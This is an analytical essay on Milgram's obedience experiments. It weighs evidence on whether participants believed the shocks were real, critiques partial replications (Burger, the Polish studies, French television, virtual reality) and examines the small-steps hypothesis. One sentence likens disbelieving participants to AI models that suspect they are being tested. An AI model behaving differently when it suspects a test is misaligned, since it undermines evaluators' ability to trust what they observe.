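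Perry's "two and a half times" is probably a ratio of odds, which makes the difference sound larger than a comparison of percentages does. In the table, 67% of full believers defied, compared with 42% of everyone else, so believers were only 1.6 times as likely to defy. The odds of defiance were 2 to 1 for believers and about 0.73 to 1 for the others, a ratio of 2.7.

All of these rates cover a mixture of conditions, including several in which almost everybody stopped. If full believers fell below the average by the same proportion in a version with 65% obedience as they did overall, their obedience rate in that version would be about 49%, or 56% with the less extreme figure for disobedience. The assumption may be wrong for any particular condition, but even with everybody who admitted a doubt excluded, these rates are far above the 1.2% that Milgram's psychology students had predicted.

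### What participants said minutes later

Participants received the questionnaire months after their sessions, together with an explanation that the shocks were fake. Milgram's staff had also recorded conversations with them immediately after the sessions, when most did not yet know this. *Normalizing trust* (Hollander and Turowetz, 2017) analysed 91 of these recordings, 46 from people who had continued to the end and 45 from people who had stopped earlier.

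*Explaining Milgram*, by Turowetz and Hollander, started with 117 conversations from five conditions and kept those in which the participant gave at least one explanation for his or her behaviour. Among the 46 obedient participants, 33 (72%) said at some point that the learner was not really being harmed. The next most common explanation was following instructions (59%), and 24% mentioned the importance of the experiment. About 10% said they were fulfilling a contract, according to *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017). The percentages add up to more than 100 because many people gave several explanations.

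The low figure for the importance of the experiment has become part of a separate dispute over engaged followership, the view that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific purpose. The 72% figure is the important one for the incredulity hypothesis, but it is easy to misread because "not really being harmed" covers at least three states of mind.

Some participants thought the shocks were fake or that nobody was receiving them. One obedient man told the experimenter, "I just figured that somebody had let him out."

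Others could have thought that the shocks hurt but did no damage, as the experimenter had encouraged them to think. Stephen Gibson's 2019 book chapter *The Obedience Experiments* describes two special prods that Milgram provided in addition to the usual four. One began, "Although the shocks may be painful, there is no permanent tissue damage." A participant who repeated this afterwards had believed the experimenter rather than seen through the deception.

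A third group trusted the experimenter to step in if the learner was in danger. "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me," one participant said. Turowetz and Hollander think that people like him assumed somebody competent was in charge and were trying to keep treating a confusing situation as normal. Griggs and Whitehead mention a similar observation from a replication at the Max Planck Institute in Germany, where participants seemed to feel that the institute would not allow anything dreadful to happen.

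| State of mind | Honest answer to whether the learner was getting painful shocks | What continuing meant to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| The shocks are fake | No | Playing a part |
| The shocks hurt but do no damage | Yes | Hurting a man who has asked to stop |
| The experimenter would prevent real harm | Yes, or unsure | Leaving the judgement of danger to somebody else |

Milgram's questionnaire asked about painful shocks, not dangerous ones. A participant could truthfully say that the shocks were painful but that the learner was not being harmed. This can explain how 80% of all respondents reported full or probable belief while 72% of the obedient participants on the recordings said the learner was not being harmed. Only participants who thought the shocks were fake clearly support the incredulity hypothesis, and we cannot tell from the 72% how many thought so.

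Orne and Holland were right that a participant who trusts the experimenter does not think he is killing anybody, but giving the shocks can be wrong without that belief. In most of Milgram's later conditions the learner demanded to be released, and giving painful shocks to a man who has withdrawn his consent is wrong even if he recovers completely. It is less bad if the participant believes the experimenter's assurance about tissue damage.

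### The reply to the incredulity hypothesis

*True Believers* (2024), by the philosophers John Doris and Edouard Machery and the psychologist Laura Niemi, argues that the incredulity hypothesis does not apply generally, because it fits poorly with participants' reports and cannot easily explain their behaviour in Milgram's experiments and the many replications. The three presented their case to a wider audience in a September 2024 Scientific American article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*.

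Their argument from self-reports holds up well against a strong version of the hypothesis. About 525 of the 656 respondents fully or probably believed the shocks were real, leaving 131 who did not. Even if all 131 had obeyed, 158 of the 289 obedient respondents (55%) would have reported at least probable belief. If the questionnaire answers are honest, most obedient participants did not think the shocks were fake.

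However, the Scientific American article makes the answers sound more direct than they were. It reports that, after the experiment, Milgram told participants the truth and asked whether they had believed the shocks were real. Most participants learned the truth and received the question by post, months after the session.

Niemi, Machery and Doris also point to how upset the participants were, and ask why anybody would be upset by shocks he knew to be fake. There is no doubt about the distress. Milgram's assistant Elms (2016), who watched about 100 sessions through a two-way mirror in the first summer, recalled that he and Milgram were astonished at the "intense emotional involvement" of most participants. Milgram's 1963 paper describes one man reduced to a "twitching, stuttering wreck". Russell points out that some critics have attacked the experiments because the deception was so convincing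 that it harmed people, and others because it was not convincing enough. These criticisms are in tension, because more severe distress makes it harder to maintain that the deception failed.

Distress is strong evidence against confident disbelief, because a person who is sure that nobody is suffering has little to be upset about, but it is much weaker evidence of full belief. Someone who suspects a trick but isn't certain, or who trusts the experimenter while listening to screams, may also sweat and stammer. Holland's tipped-off participants don't resolve the question, because he had told some of them to act and the others still expected to cause discomfort. The recordings allow a better test. If distress rises with belief, obedient participants who later reported doubts should have sounded calmer during their sessions than those who reported none.

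The article's claim that obedient and disobedient participants reported "very similar levels of belief" is harder to accept. In the table above, 67% of defiant respondents and 43% of obedient ones fully believed the shocks were real. With the less extreme estimate, the shares are 62% and 48%. A gap of 14 to 24 percentage points is not trivial, and it is consistent with Murata's comparison of average shocks. Niemi, Machery and Doris may be counting people who believed with some doubts as believers, as Milgram did, which could make the two groups look more alike. Part of the difference between their claim and Perry's would then come from how these doubtful participants are classified.

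Finally, they argue that the behaviour recurs elsewhere, counting 20 replications that follow Milgram to varying degrees. In one, participants followed instructions to make negative comments to supposed job applicants until the applicants failed a test and lost their chance of a job. This harm is more believable than electrocution at a university, so the obedience is harder to attribute to disbelief. Replications that use a shock generator in a respectable laboratory are weaker evidence against disbelief, because they may reproduce participants' trust in the institution along with their obedience, as the observation from the Max Planck Institute suggests.

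### Whether behaviour shaped the reported beliefs

Perry and her colleagues conclude that scepticism increased obedience and that the perception of pain increased defiance. But whether participants obeyed could also have influenced what they later said they had believed. A man who had just given a stranger 450 volts had a strong motive to decide that he had never really believed in the shocks, while a man who had refused could take more credit if he had fully believed in them. Either motive would produce Murata's pattern even if the two groups had believed equally at the time.

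Reports distorted in this way could plausibly account for the whole difference. The obedient group's true rate of full belief would match the defiant group's if 40 to 70 of the about 289 obedient respondents, or between one in seven and one in four, had fully believed during the session but ticked a more doubtful answer later. A shift of that size is possible given the long delay and the embarrassing news that arrived with the questionnaire, but nobody can confirm it from the answers alone.

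Other pressures would have affected both groups. A participant who had just learned that the experiment was a hoax might exaggerate his doubts to avoid looking gullible. Orne's pact of ignorance works in the opposite direction, because a participant who wants his data to be useful may claim he believed the shocks were real. These pressures could partly cancel out, but there is no way to know by how much.

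The recorded conversations avoid the delay and, for most participants, the influence of the revelation, but they have a similar weakness because the experimenter himself asked the questions. When he asked an obedient participant why he had kept going, "I thought you would have stopped me" was both an explanation and an excuse, and it politely put some of the responsibility back on the experimenter. Also, if the experimenter had already assured a participant that the learner was all right, the participant's remark that nobody had been harmed might only repeat that assurance.

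To test whether doubt causes obedience or is an excuse made afterwards, a researcher has to change what people believe before they act. Holland came close to doing this by tipping off some participants, and his result does not fit easily with Murata's. If doubt makes people more obedient, the tipped-off participants should have obeyed more than those in the ordinary condition, but they did not obey significantly more. The ordinary participants may already have been so sceptical that a warning added little, as Orne and Holland believed. Another possibility is that belief has little influence on obedience and the link in the questionnaires comes mostly from excuses made afterwards, which would favour Milgram. Holland's figure of three-quarters disbelief supports the first explanation, but it also comes from what participants reported after they had acted.

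### Continuing in spite of doubt

Russell and Robert Gregory argue that the dispute over belief matters less than Milgram thought. In the standard version, a wall separated the teacher from the learner, so a suspicious participant could not be certain that the shocks were fake. If he continued, he was risking another man's safety. Some participants saw it this way themselves. One who stopped said that, "plant or not", he would not take a chance on the learner getting hurt. Another, in the condition with friends and relatives, told the experimenter that he didn't believe what was happening. When the experimenter asked why he didn't just go on and finish, he answered, "I can't take that chance."

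This argument preserves much of Milgram's result, since a 10% chance of seriously injuring somebody is a compelling reason to stop when stopping would only mean an awkward conversation. But it changes the result from one about knowingly torturing a man to one about gambling that a respectable institution has the situation under control. Orne and Holland note that people take this kind of risk all the time, when they drive away from a garage without checking the brakes or swallow the pills a doctor prescribes. Such trust is usually sensible, but a screaming learner is much stronger evidence of danger than a driver normally has.

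Russell and Gregory's argument does not cover participants who were sure that the shocks were fake. Orne and Holland maintained that these participants were effectively in a different experiment from those who believed the shocks were real. The same problem arises with AI models that recognise or suspect that they are being tested. Confident disbelievers were a minority even among obedient participants if the questionnaire is roughly right, but there may have been many more of them if Holland's interviews are a better guide.

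Milgram's questionnaire also had participants choose one answer about their belief for the whole session, so it did not record changes in belief, which matter for incremental wrongdoing. One participant said that at first he had thought it might not be the learner yelling, but that he had become "kinda convinced" it was. Each shock probably seemed worse to him than the last. Another participant might have believed the shocks were real at 75 volts and begun to doubt it at 300, when the experimenter still showed no concern. He may not have thought he was doing anything worse at the end than at the beginning, even though the voltage had risen.

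## What partial replications of Milgram can show

Ethics boards would not approve Milgram's full procedure today, so most researchers repeat only part of it. Some stop the shocks early, some turn away volunteers who might become upset, and some use a victim that participants know is a computer animation. People call all of these studies replications, but they measure different things, and how well they support his findings depends on what the researchers left out.

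### Burger's shortened experiment

Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, ran the best-known partial replication in 2006. NPR reports that the ABC programme *Primetime* asked him to do it and filmed the sessions. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) describes how 70 adults went through the first third of Milgram's heart-trouble version, in which the learner first demands to be let out at 150 volts.

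Burger turned away volunteers who had heard of Milgram's studies, then used personal interviews and questions about stress to exclude anyone likely to react badly. The screening removed well over half of the volunteers. He repeatedly told the rest that they could leave at any time and still keep their $50. The sample shock he gave them was 15 volts instead of Milgram's 45.

The session then followed Milgram's script, including the four prods, for the first ten switches. After the 150-volt shock, the learner protested and asked to be released. If the teacher moved on to the next question, the experimenter ended the session and immediately explained that the shocks were fake. Burger therefore measured whether participants were willing to shock someone who had asked to be released, but no participant actually gave such a shock.

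In the basic condition, 28 of 40 participants (70%) were willing to continue. At the same point in Milgram's version, 33 of 40 (82.5%) had continued. The difference is not statistically significant, and Burger describes the modern rate as only slightly lower. But with 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of about 6 percentage points to a fall of about 30, so the result is compatible with either no change since the 1960s or a large decline.

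The other 30 participants first watched an actor, posing as a fellow teacher, quietly refuse to go beyond 90 volts. The experimenter then asked the participant to take over. Burger expected many people to follow the actor's example, but 19 of the 30 (63%) were willing to continue past 150 volts. In Milgram's study, only 10% reached 450 volts after two fellow teachers refused, so Burger's result looks like a failure to replicate one of the strongest effects in the original series.

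The two conditions differ too much to support that conclusion. Miller points out in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that Burger used one refusing teacher instead of two, made the refusal less dramatic and placed it before the participant had pressed any switch. Milgram's two rebels quit after 150 and 210 volts, and Burger's sessions ended before the point where the second one quit. The outcomes also differ, since Milgram's 10% refers to the last switch and Burger's 63% to the tenth. With only 30 participants, Burger's data do not rule out a drop of up to about 28 percentage points.

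### The step from 150 volts to 450

Burger stopped at 150 volts because of a pattern in Milgram's data. In the heart-trouble version, 26 of the 33 men who went past 150 volts continued to the end, which is 79%. If the same holds for modern participants, the obedience rate in a full replication would be:

0.70 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55

Both percentages come from small groups. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 82% for Burger's 70%, and about 62% to 89% for Milgram's 79%. Multiplying the lower limits gives 34% and multiplying the upper limits gives 73%, but chance is unlikely to push both percentages so far in the same direction. The combined interval is therefore narrower, at roughly 40% to 70%, and includes Milgram's own 65%.

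That interval accounts only for chance variation. It also depends on the assumption that modern participants who pass 150 volts would then behave like Milgram's, which nobody can check without running the rest of the experiment. Other assumptions are about as plausible and give different estimates.

| Assumption about people who pass 150 volts | Share who would finish | Estimated obedience rate |
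|---|---|---|
| They behave as Milgram's participants did | 79% | 55% |
| The five extra people who refused early are the kind who would have refused later in Milgram's day | 93% | 65% |
| Refusal after 150 volts has risen in the same proportion as refusal up to that point | 64% | 45% |

Under the middle assumption, people only make up their minds sooner than they used to, and the final rate has not changed. Under the last, the rate has fallen by 20 percentage points. Burger's data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

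In the version of the experiment that Burger copied, seven of the 14 men who refused did so after 150 volts, so a study that ends there misses half of the refusals. *Obedience Lite*, by Milgram's former assistant Elms, makes a similar point from a wider set of conditions. Nearly two-thirds of those who refused in these conditions did so at a voltage other than 150, although no other single switch produced as many refusals.

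The 79% figure also depends on the learner's protest. In Milgram's 1963 experiment, the learner was silent until 300 volts, and, as Miller notes, no participant stopped before that point. All 40 men therefore went past 150 volts, and 65% of them continued to the end. Going past 150 volts is informative about a participant only if the learner has given him a reason to stop there.

### Objections to the comparison with Milgram

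Elms thinks Burger removed most of what made the original experiment relevant to atrocities. In the original, the learner's screams and final silence, and most of the participants' distress, came after 150 volts, where Burger stopped. Psychologists already knew that people will follow mildly unpleasant instructions, such as to keep eating bitter crackers, and Elms fears the shortened experiment is closer to a test of that kind of obedience.

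He also argues that Burger's precautions probably raised obedience. Burger screened out people who knew about Milgram's findings or seemed likely to find the experience upsetting, and these people may have been the most likely to refuse. The 15-volt sample shock feels like a slight tickle, which may have led participants to think the generator was weak. If so, some continued because they thought the learner was exaggerating.

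The repeated reminders that participants could leave probably worked in the opposite direction, since Milgram's teachers received no such clear permission. Miller finds it odd that Burger combined these reminders with a prod telling people they had no choice. Nobody has measured how large any of these influences was, so 70% could be too high or too low an estimate of what Milgram's exact procedure would produce today. This uncertainty matters more for Burger's question of whether people would still obey than for the basic finding. None of the objections makes it likely that only a handful of unscreened people would continue.

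Miller is more favourable to the early stop and finds it a convincing way to predict who will continue, but he doubts the comparison for another reason. Milgram reported two surprises in 1963, the high obedience rate and the extreme tension of people who obeyed. Burger reproduced a high rate but gave no information about his participants' emotions, and his screening had removed those most likely to show them. Miller suggests that people at the lower voltages may be obeying fairly willingly, without the conflict that Milgram's participants showed later.

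Judges searched transcripts from Burger's replication for spontaneous comments in which a participant took responsibility for the learner's suffering. Burger (2011) reports in *Alive and well after all these years* that 66.7% of those who stopped early made at least one such comment, compared with 12.2% of those who continued. This fits Miller's suggestion that most people who continued were not yet badly torn, though a participant may worry without saying so.

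The 2011 article does not address Elms's and Miller's objections, and repeats that the 79% figure allows "reasonable estimates" of what participants would have done in the full procedure. That is fair for a rough estimate, provided that readers also see how wide its range is. Miller advises dropping the direct comparison with the 1960s and using the shortened procedure to compare groups within the same study, where everyone has gone through the same screening and heard the same reminders.

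### The Polish experiments

A team at SWPS University in Poland has used the shortened procedure for several years. Their best-known study, *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017), tested 40 men and 40 women using a generator with ten buttons. Participants signed a consent form stating that they could withdraw at any moment. Ninety per cent (72 of 80) pressed the tenth button, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%.

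The team varied the sex of the learner because they expected people to be more reluctant to hurt a woman. According to the news site Quartz, three times as many participants refused when the learner was a woman. Only eight people refused in all, so the split was six to two, which chance could easily produce. The researchers therefore drew no firm conclusion from it.

The Polish study's 90% is higher than Burger's 70% and Milgram's 82.5%, but it does not show that Poles are more obedient than Americans. The Polish figure counts everyone who pressed the tenth button. To count as obedient in Burger's study, participants also had to show that they would go on after hearing the learner's protest. A person who gave the 150-volt shock but refused to continue when the learner protested would count as obedient in the Polish study and disobedient in Burger's.

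In a later experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Doliński (2025) removed the learner's final demand for release to protect participants from stress. The learner grunted at the first three shocks and then cried out more and more loudly, but never asked to leave. Without that demand, the 79% from Milgram's heart-trouble version no longer applies, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by 90% to get an obedience rate of 71%.

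Smith (2017) reports in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* that the Polish team treated the share of participants who pressed the tenth button as a good guide to how many would have continued to the end. Milgram's 1963 result is a reason to be cautious about this, since all of his participants pressed the tenth switch but more than a third later refused to continue.

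Grzyb and Doliński pointed out that Milgram's "teacher" doesn't teach, but only tests the learner and punishes his mistakes. A real teacher is partly responsible for a pupil's failures, so they expected people who had done some teaching to be less willing to punish. They assigned 40 participants to each of two groups. In one, the learner spent eight minutes alone memorising eight pairs of syllables, such as BA and BO. In the other, the participant spent those eight minutes teaching him the pairs. The test and the shocks were then the same for both groups.

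Thirty-six of the 40 participants who only examined the learner (90%) pressed the tenth switch, compared with 31 of the 40 who had taught him (77.5%). The odds of refusing were 2.61 times as high for teachers (confidence interval 0.73 to 9.32), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Grzyb and Doliński think the size of this ratio suggests a real difference. However, their Bayesian analysis found the result about seven times as likely if teaching had no effect. They describe the Bayesian results as inconclusive, which is the safer reading of the whole comparison.

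The groups differed more clearly in how many participants needed prods from the experimenter. Half of the teachers needed at least one, whereas most of the examiners needed none, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Grzyb and Doliński suggest that hesitation may be an early sign of refusal. If so, some of the teachers might have stopped if the shocks had continued. But they might also have hesitated and still gone on to the end, as many of Milgram's obedient participants did. The teachers had also spent more time with the learner, which could explain their hesitation, although Grzyb and Doliński cite earlier studies in which time together had no effect.

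Grzyb and Doliński also asked participants afterwards whether they had believed the shocks were real, and report that none of the 80 had any doubt. In Milgram's questionnaire, only about 56% reported full belief. Perhaps a learner who grunts and cries out but makes no speeches is more convincing, or perhaps participants were reluctant to tell a psychologist that they had seen through his experiment. Such complete agreement also raises the suspicion that the questioning did not press participants hard enough to reveal doubts.

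The same laboratory has varied other features with very little effect. According to Science in Poland, a news service, 18 of 20 people pressed all ten buttons when a robot gave the orders, the same as with a human professor. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment with 80 people in which 88% obeyed a female professor and 90% a male one. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, some participants expected to change places with the learner and receive shocks for their own mistakes, and nearly all of them still obeyed.

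The shortened procedure is poor at detecting differences between conditions, so finding none is compatible with the wide variation in obedience between Milgram's conditions. When 18 of 20 people obey in the comparison group, obedience in the other group must fall to about 12 of 20 before the difference reaches the usual threshold for significance. A change that would lead many people to refuse at 300 volts might also have no visible effect on the first ten buttons. These studies show repeatedly that about nine in ten Polish volunteers will give the early shocks, but they cannot show that the variations have no effect on obedience later in the series.

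### Television and virtual reality

The French study *The prescriptive power of the television host* (Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé, 2012) avoided the need to extrapolate by keeping the full range of shocks. It moved the experiment to a television studio with an audience of about 100, where a host told participants to punish a contestant's wrong answers with shocks that rose from 20 to 460 volts in 20-volt steps. Participants believed they were testing a new game show, with no prize money. The researchers considered Burger's 150-volt limit but rejected it because, they argued, willingness to harm somebody is wrong however much pain is involved.

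Macmillan's *The Game of Death*, a textbook page named after the resulting television programme, gives the share who obeyed the host as 81%, which matches 26 of the 32 people in the standard condition. This is direct evidence that most people can continue to the end under a different kind of authority. The comparison with Milgram is looser, however, because the host could call on the audience to encourage a reluctant participant, which no teacher at Yale faced. Participants could also reasonably assume that a television company would not electrocute a contestant in front of 100 people, so the doubts about whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real apply here too.

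The Independent's *The electrifying power of game show hosts* reports that obedience fell to 28% when the host left the stage. Milgram also found lower obedience when the experimenter was absent, but this condition had only seven participants, so 28% represents two people, with a confidence interval of about 8% to 64%. The researchers added the condition late, after noticing that obedience did not fall when a production assistant rushed on stage to call the game immoral.

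Other versions that kept the full range of shocks had even greater limitations. An American television version, described in Scientific American, had time to test only six people, who thought they were auditioning for a reality show. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged five of Milgram's conditions with 14 professional actors, who developed characters with a director and then entered the experiment without knowing what would happen. Using actors allowed the shocks to go to the maximum. But the results cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary people obey, because each condition had only about three participants, all of them playing a part.

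Virtual reality removes the deception, because participants know that the person they are shocking is not real. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, had 34 people give 20 increasing shocks to a computer-generated woman. Twenty-three of them could see and hear her, and she protested that she had never agreed to this. The other 11 received her answers as text and heard no protests.

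All 11 people in the text condition gave every shock, compared with 17 of the 23 (74%) who could see and hear the learner. Of the six who stopped early, three did so after the nineteenth shock, when her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text condition. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 near the end, and two people admitted they had stressed the correct answers to help her.

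These obedience rates are weak evidence of willingness to harm, because continuing hurt nobody. The stress is more informative, because Milgram's defenders cite his participants' distress as evidence that they believed the shocks were real. Slater and colleagues found a measurable rise in stress in people who were certain that nobody was suffering. The rise was modest compared with the distress Milgram described, so his most distressed participants probably believed that something was wrong. But those who were only tense may have been sure that the shocks were fake.

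### What the obedience rates can support

These studies bear on only one of the five claims that writers draw from the human research, that many people continue to the last switch. Burger's results and the Polish ones make it hard to dismiss Milgram's high rates as a product of his particular experimenter or of America in the early 1960s. They show that most screened volunteers continue through the early part of the shock series. The French study is the best modern evidence that most people in such a situation can reach the last switch, but it tested only 32 people in its standard condition, all in one studio. We can only estimate how many people would finish Milgram's own procedure today. The estimate is something like 55%, with a wide range on either side.

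None of these studies tests the effect of gradual steps, because they all kept Milgram's gradual series and had no comparison group without it. The number of steps differed between studies (10 in Poland, 20 in virtual reality and 23 on French television), but so did the authority, the victim and the country. Burger lists small increments first among the reasons people obeyed Milgram, but he says he is guessing when he predicts that few if any participants would press the switch if they had to begin at 450 volts. The Polish team has since run a separate experiment comparing a single strong shock with a gradual series.

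The other three claims, about repeated dishonesty, failing investments and observers of slowly worsening conduct, need tasks that these experiments do not contain.

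## Whether small steps themselves raise compliance

In 1981 the psychologist S. J. Gilbert proposed that the gradual increase in the shocks helped produce the obedience Milgram observed. The series started with an innocuous shock and rose in equal steps, so it offered no clear point to stop. Grzyb and Doliński explain in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that a 15-volt shock does little more than signal to the learner that he has made a mistake. Somebody who has given it has no strong reason to refuse 30 volts, and the same applies to each later step. A teacher who wants to refuse 165 volts has just given 150, and he has to explain to the experimenter and to himself why another 15 volts should make the difference.

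The shocks increased by equal numbers of volts, but not by equal proportions. The second shock was twice as strong as the first, whereas the last was about 3% stronger than the one before it. If people judge each shock by comparison with the previous one, the increases became harder to notice as the shocks became more dangerous. The labels on the generator made the increases easier to notice, because the wording changed every four switches, from slight shock to moderate to strong and eventually to danger. A teacher looking for a place to stop could have chosen any of these changes in wording.

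Gilbert's argument contains two ideas, and one could be true without the other. If the foot-in-the-door effect operates, each act of compliance makes the person more willing to perform the next. If the only problem is the missing stopping point, the person may be no more willing at the tenth switch than at the first, but he lacks a good occasion to refuse and will take one if it comes. The two ideas imply different predictions about when people quit.

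Textbooks often treat it as settled that small steps raise compliance. One from Macmillan quotes the psychologist Philip Zimbardo as saying, "All evil begins with 15 volts." Another, from W. W. Norton, compares human behaviour to a ball rolling down a slope and says Milgram's experiments will show how powerful such slopes can be. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Doliński extend the idea to Nazi Germany, suggesting that people who had painted a Star of David on a Jewish shop window were easier to persuade to throw a stone through it, and later to do far worse. But the order of events alone doesn't show what the painting contributed. A historian would also need to know how many people who had never painted a window were equally ready to throw the stone.

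Milgram could not make the comparison either, because teachers in nearly all his conditions used the same sequence of 30 switches. Obedience in those conditions ranged from 10% or less to 92.5%, so the small steps alone were not enough to make most people continue to the last switch. They might still have raised obedience in every condition.

### The one-shock experiment

The obvious test is to ask some participants for a severe shock straight away. Doliński and Grzyb did this in *One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks* (2016), using the shortened procedure that ends at the tenth switch, 150 volts. The result did not establish Gilbert's explanation, and a year later, in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, they cited the experiment when they wrote that his interpretation "has not been demonstrated empirically yet". They then used that interpretation anyway to explain the growth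 of totalitarian movements.

Grzyb and Doliński (2020), in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*, tested the hypothesis again in two studies. In their 2025 article on teachers and examiners, they still list Gilbert's account as one of several proposals and defend a different one, Milgram's idea that people under authority stop feeling responsible for what they do. So the researchers who have done the most to test the gradual-step effect in Milgram's setting do not present it as an established cause of obedience.

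Failing to demonstrate that small steps raise compliance is far from disproving it, especially in this procedure. About 90% of Polish participants press all ten switches in the gradual series, which leaves little room for the steps to raise the rate. An effect would have to appear as lower obedience among people asked for the severe shock at once, and small groups would reveal only a very large drop. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of a significant result, if 90% obey after the gradual series.

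| Obedience when the severe shock comes first | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 200 |
| 70% | About 62 |
| 60% | About 32 |
| 50% | About 20 |

The same laboratory has typically tested 20 or 40 people in each condition. With 40, an experiment could reliably detect the effect of small steps only if they raised obedience by roughly 25 percentage points or more. It would usually miss an increase of 10 points, which would matter a great deal in an army or a company.

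Another difficulty is that the Polish study stopped at 150 volts, whereas Gilbert was trying to explain how people reach 450. The generator labels 150 volts a "strong" shock, which is only the third of its seven labelled bands, and the gradual group reaches it in nine small steps. Most people might agree to give 150 volts without any preparation but refuse to give 450 unless they had worked up to it. The steps could then be essential in Milgram's experiment even if they made no difference in the Polish one. No result at 150 volts could contradict Burger's guess that few people would begin at 450.

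The two groups also differ in what they have heard. By the tenth switch, people who have gone through the series have heard the learner grunt and then cry out with increasing force, while people who begin there have heard nothing. The cries give the gradual group more reason to refuse, which could cancel out any increase in compliance caused by the steps. If the two groups complied equally, the steps might have no effect, or the two influences might have balanced.

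### Milgram's free-choice condition

In one of Milgram's conditions, teachers could choose any shock level after each mistake instead of being told to raise it, and only 1 of 40 ever used 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* found the same pattern more generally. In *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, published in The Conversation, the same researchers identify the experimenter's instruction to keep raising the shocks as the most powerful factor in their analysis.

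This is good evidence against a strong reading of Zimbardo's line. If giving mild shocks were enough by itself to lead people to give severe ones, at least a fair number of these participants should have kept increasing the shocks, but 39 of 40 never reached the maximum.

The free-choice result is weaker evidence against Gilbert, whose argument concerns steps that somebody else imposes. The free-choice teachers could repeat the same mild shock for the whole session and still do everything the experimenter asked, whereas teachers ordered to move up a switch each time had to disobey to hold the level steady. Small steps might have no effect on their own but still make an order to escalate easier to follow. Testing this would require giving orders to both groups but raising the shocks in small steps for only one.

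### Refusals at the learner's first demand

The timing of refusals is more informative. In *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008), Dominic Packer combined data from eight of Milgram's experiments. In all eight, participants were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. Experiments with lower obedience also had more refusals at 150 volts, and no other voltage showed this relationship. Packer found no association between refusals and the learner's increasingly intense expressions of pain.

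Part of the link between refusals at 150 volts and overall obedience is arithmetic. Those refusals count towards the total, and the number of refusals has the most room to vary between experiments at the switch where refusals are most common. This problem does not affect the finding that refusals peaked at 150 volts, although, as Elms pointed out, most refusals came at other voltages.

A cluster of refusals at one switch suggests that participants were responding to something that happened there. If each participant had quit when the voltage passed a private limit, and those limits varied, refusals would be spread over many switches. Milgram's 1963 version helps to show that the voltage was not responsible for the cluster. All 40 participants in that version went past 150 volts, where the learner was still silent. In the version where the learner mentioned heart trouble and protested aloud,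 seven of 40 had stopped by that point. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time, although Milgram ran the two versions months apart and did not randomly assign people to them.

Participants refused later when the learner protested later. An Open University course page lists stopping points that match the 1963 version, although it pairs them with the spoken protests from a later version. Five people stopped after the 300-volt shock, when the learner first pounded on the wall, four stopped after the next shock, and only five others stopped before the end. All 40 participants therefore pressed the first 20 switches, about 12% of those remaining refused at each of the next two, and the rate then fell to roughly 2% per switch.

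The fall to 2% could mean that each shock made participants more committed to continuing, but it could also occur if nobody changed at all. Suppose ten of the 40 participants have a 50% chance of refusing at each switch after the first protest, and the other 30 will never refuse. On average, five stop at the first opportunity, 2.5 at the next and 1.25 at the one after. The number falls because the people likely to refuse are leaving the group. Milgram's totals are not enough to distinguish this sorting of people from a change within each person.

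These data therefore fit a response to one event better than gradual drift. The learner's demand for release at 150 volts also seems to matter because, until then, a teacher could tell himself that the man had volunteered for some discomfort. The demand probably also brought the first open disagreement with the experimenter, so Packer's analysis cannot show whether people were responding to the learner's change of mind or to having to take sides.

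The later Polish results are a small reason to doubt that the learner's demand for release fully explains why participants stop. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, the learner grunted and then screamed, but the script contained no demand for release, and five of the 40 participants still refused to continue. One stopped at the fourth switch, one at the seventh and three at the eighth. Five people are too few to establish a pattern.

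The cluster of refusals at 150 volts partly supports Gilbert's explanation. If people keep going because the series has no natural stopping point, they should quit when the learner supplies one, and some did. The cluster counts against the idea that willingness simply builds from switch to switch, since participants had already given ten shocks when they were most likely to refuse. But without a group that began at 150 volts, nobody can tell whether the earlier shocks reduced the number of refusals.

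### The foot-in-the-door effect outside the laboratory

Researchers who study everyday requests have made a comparison that Milgram did not, between people who receive a small request before a large one and people who receive only the large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser did so first, in 1966, by telephoning women at home in California. They asked some of the women to answer a few questions about household soaps. Three days later they made a much larger request, to let five or six men spend two hours in the house listing the products in it. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request, a difference equivalent to a d of about 0.75.

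*To comply or not comply* (1975) reports an experiment in which some people first received a small request, some a large one and some none. All were then asked to answer 30 questions for a public service organisation, a moderate request. After the small request 52% agreed, compared with 33% of those with no earlier request and 22% of those who had first received the large one. The second request came from a different organisation, so a feeling of obligation to the original caller is an unlikely explanation. The experiment tested self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, so somebody who has just helped concludes that she is a helpful person and acts accordingly. Another proposed cause is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's actions. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) discuss their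 failure to replicate a major experimental test of dissonance theory, but they agree that this failure does not disprove the theory.

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that meta-analyses tend to find small foot-in-the-door effects, and that no later study has found one as large as Freedman and Fraser's. By the usual convention, a small effect is a d of 0.2, which would raise agreement from Freedman and Fraser's baseline of 22% to about 29%, rather than the 53% they found.

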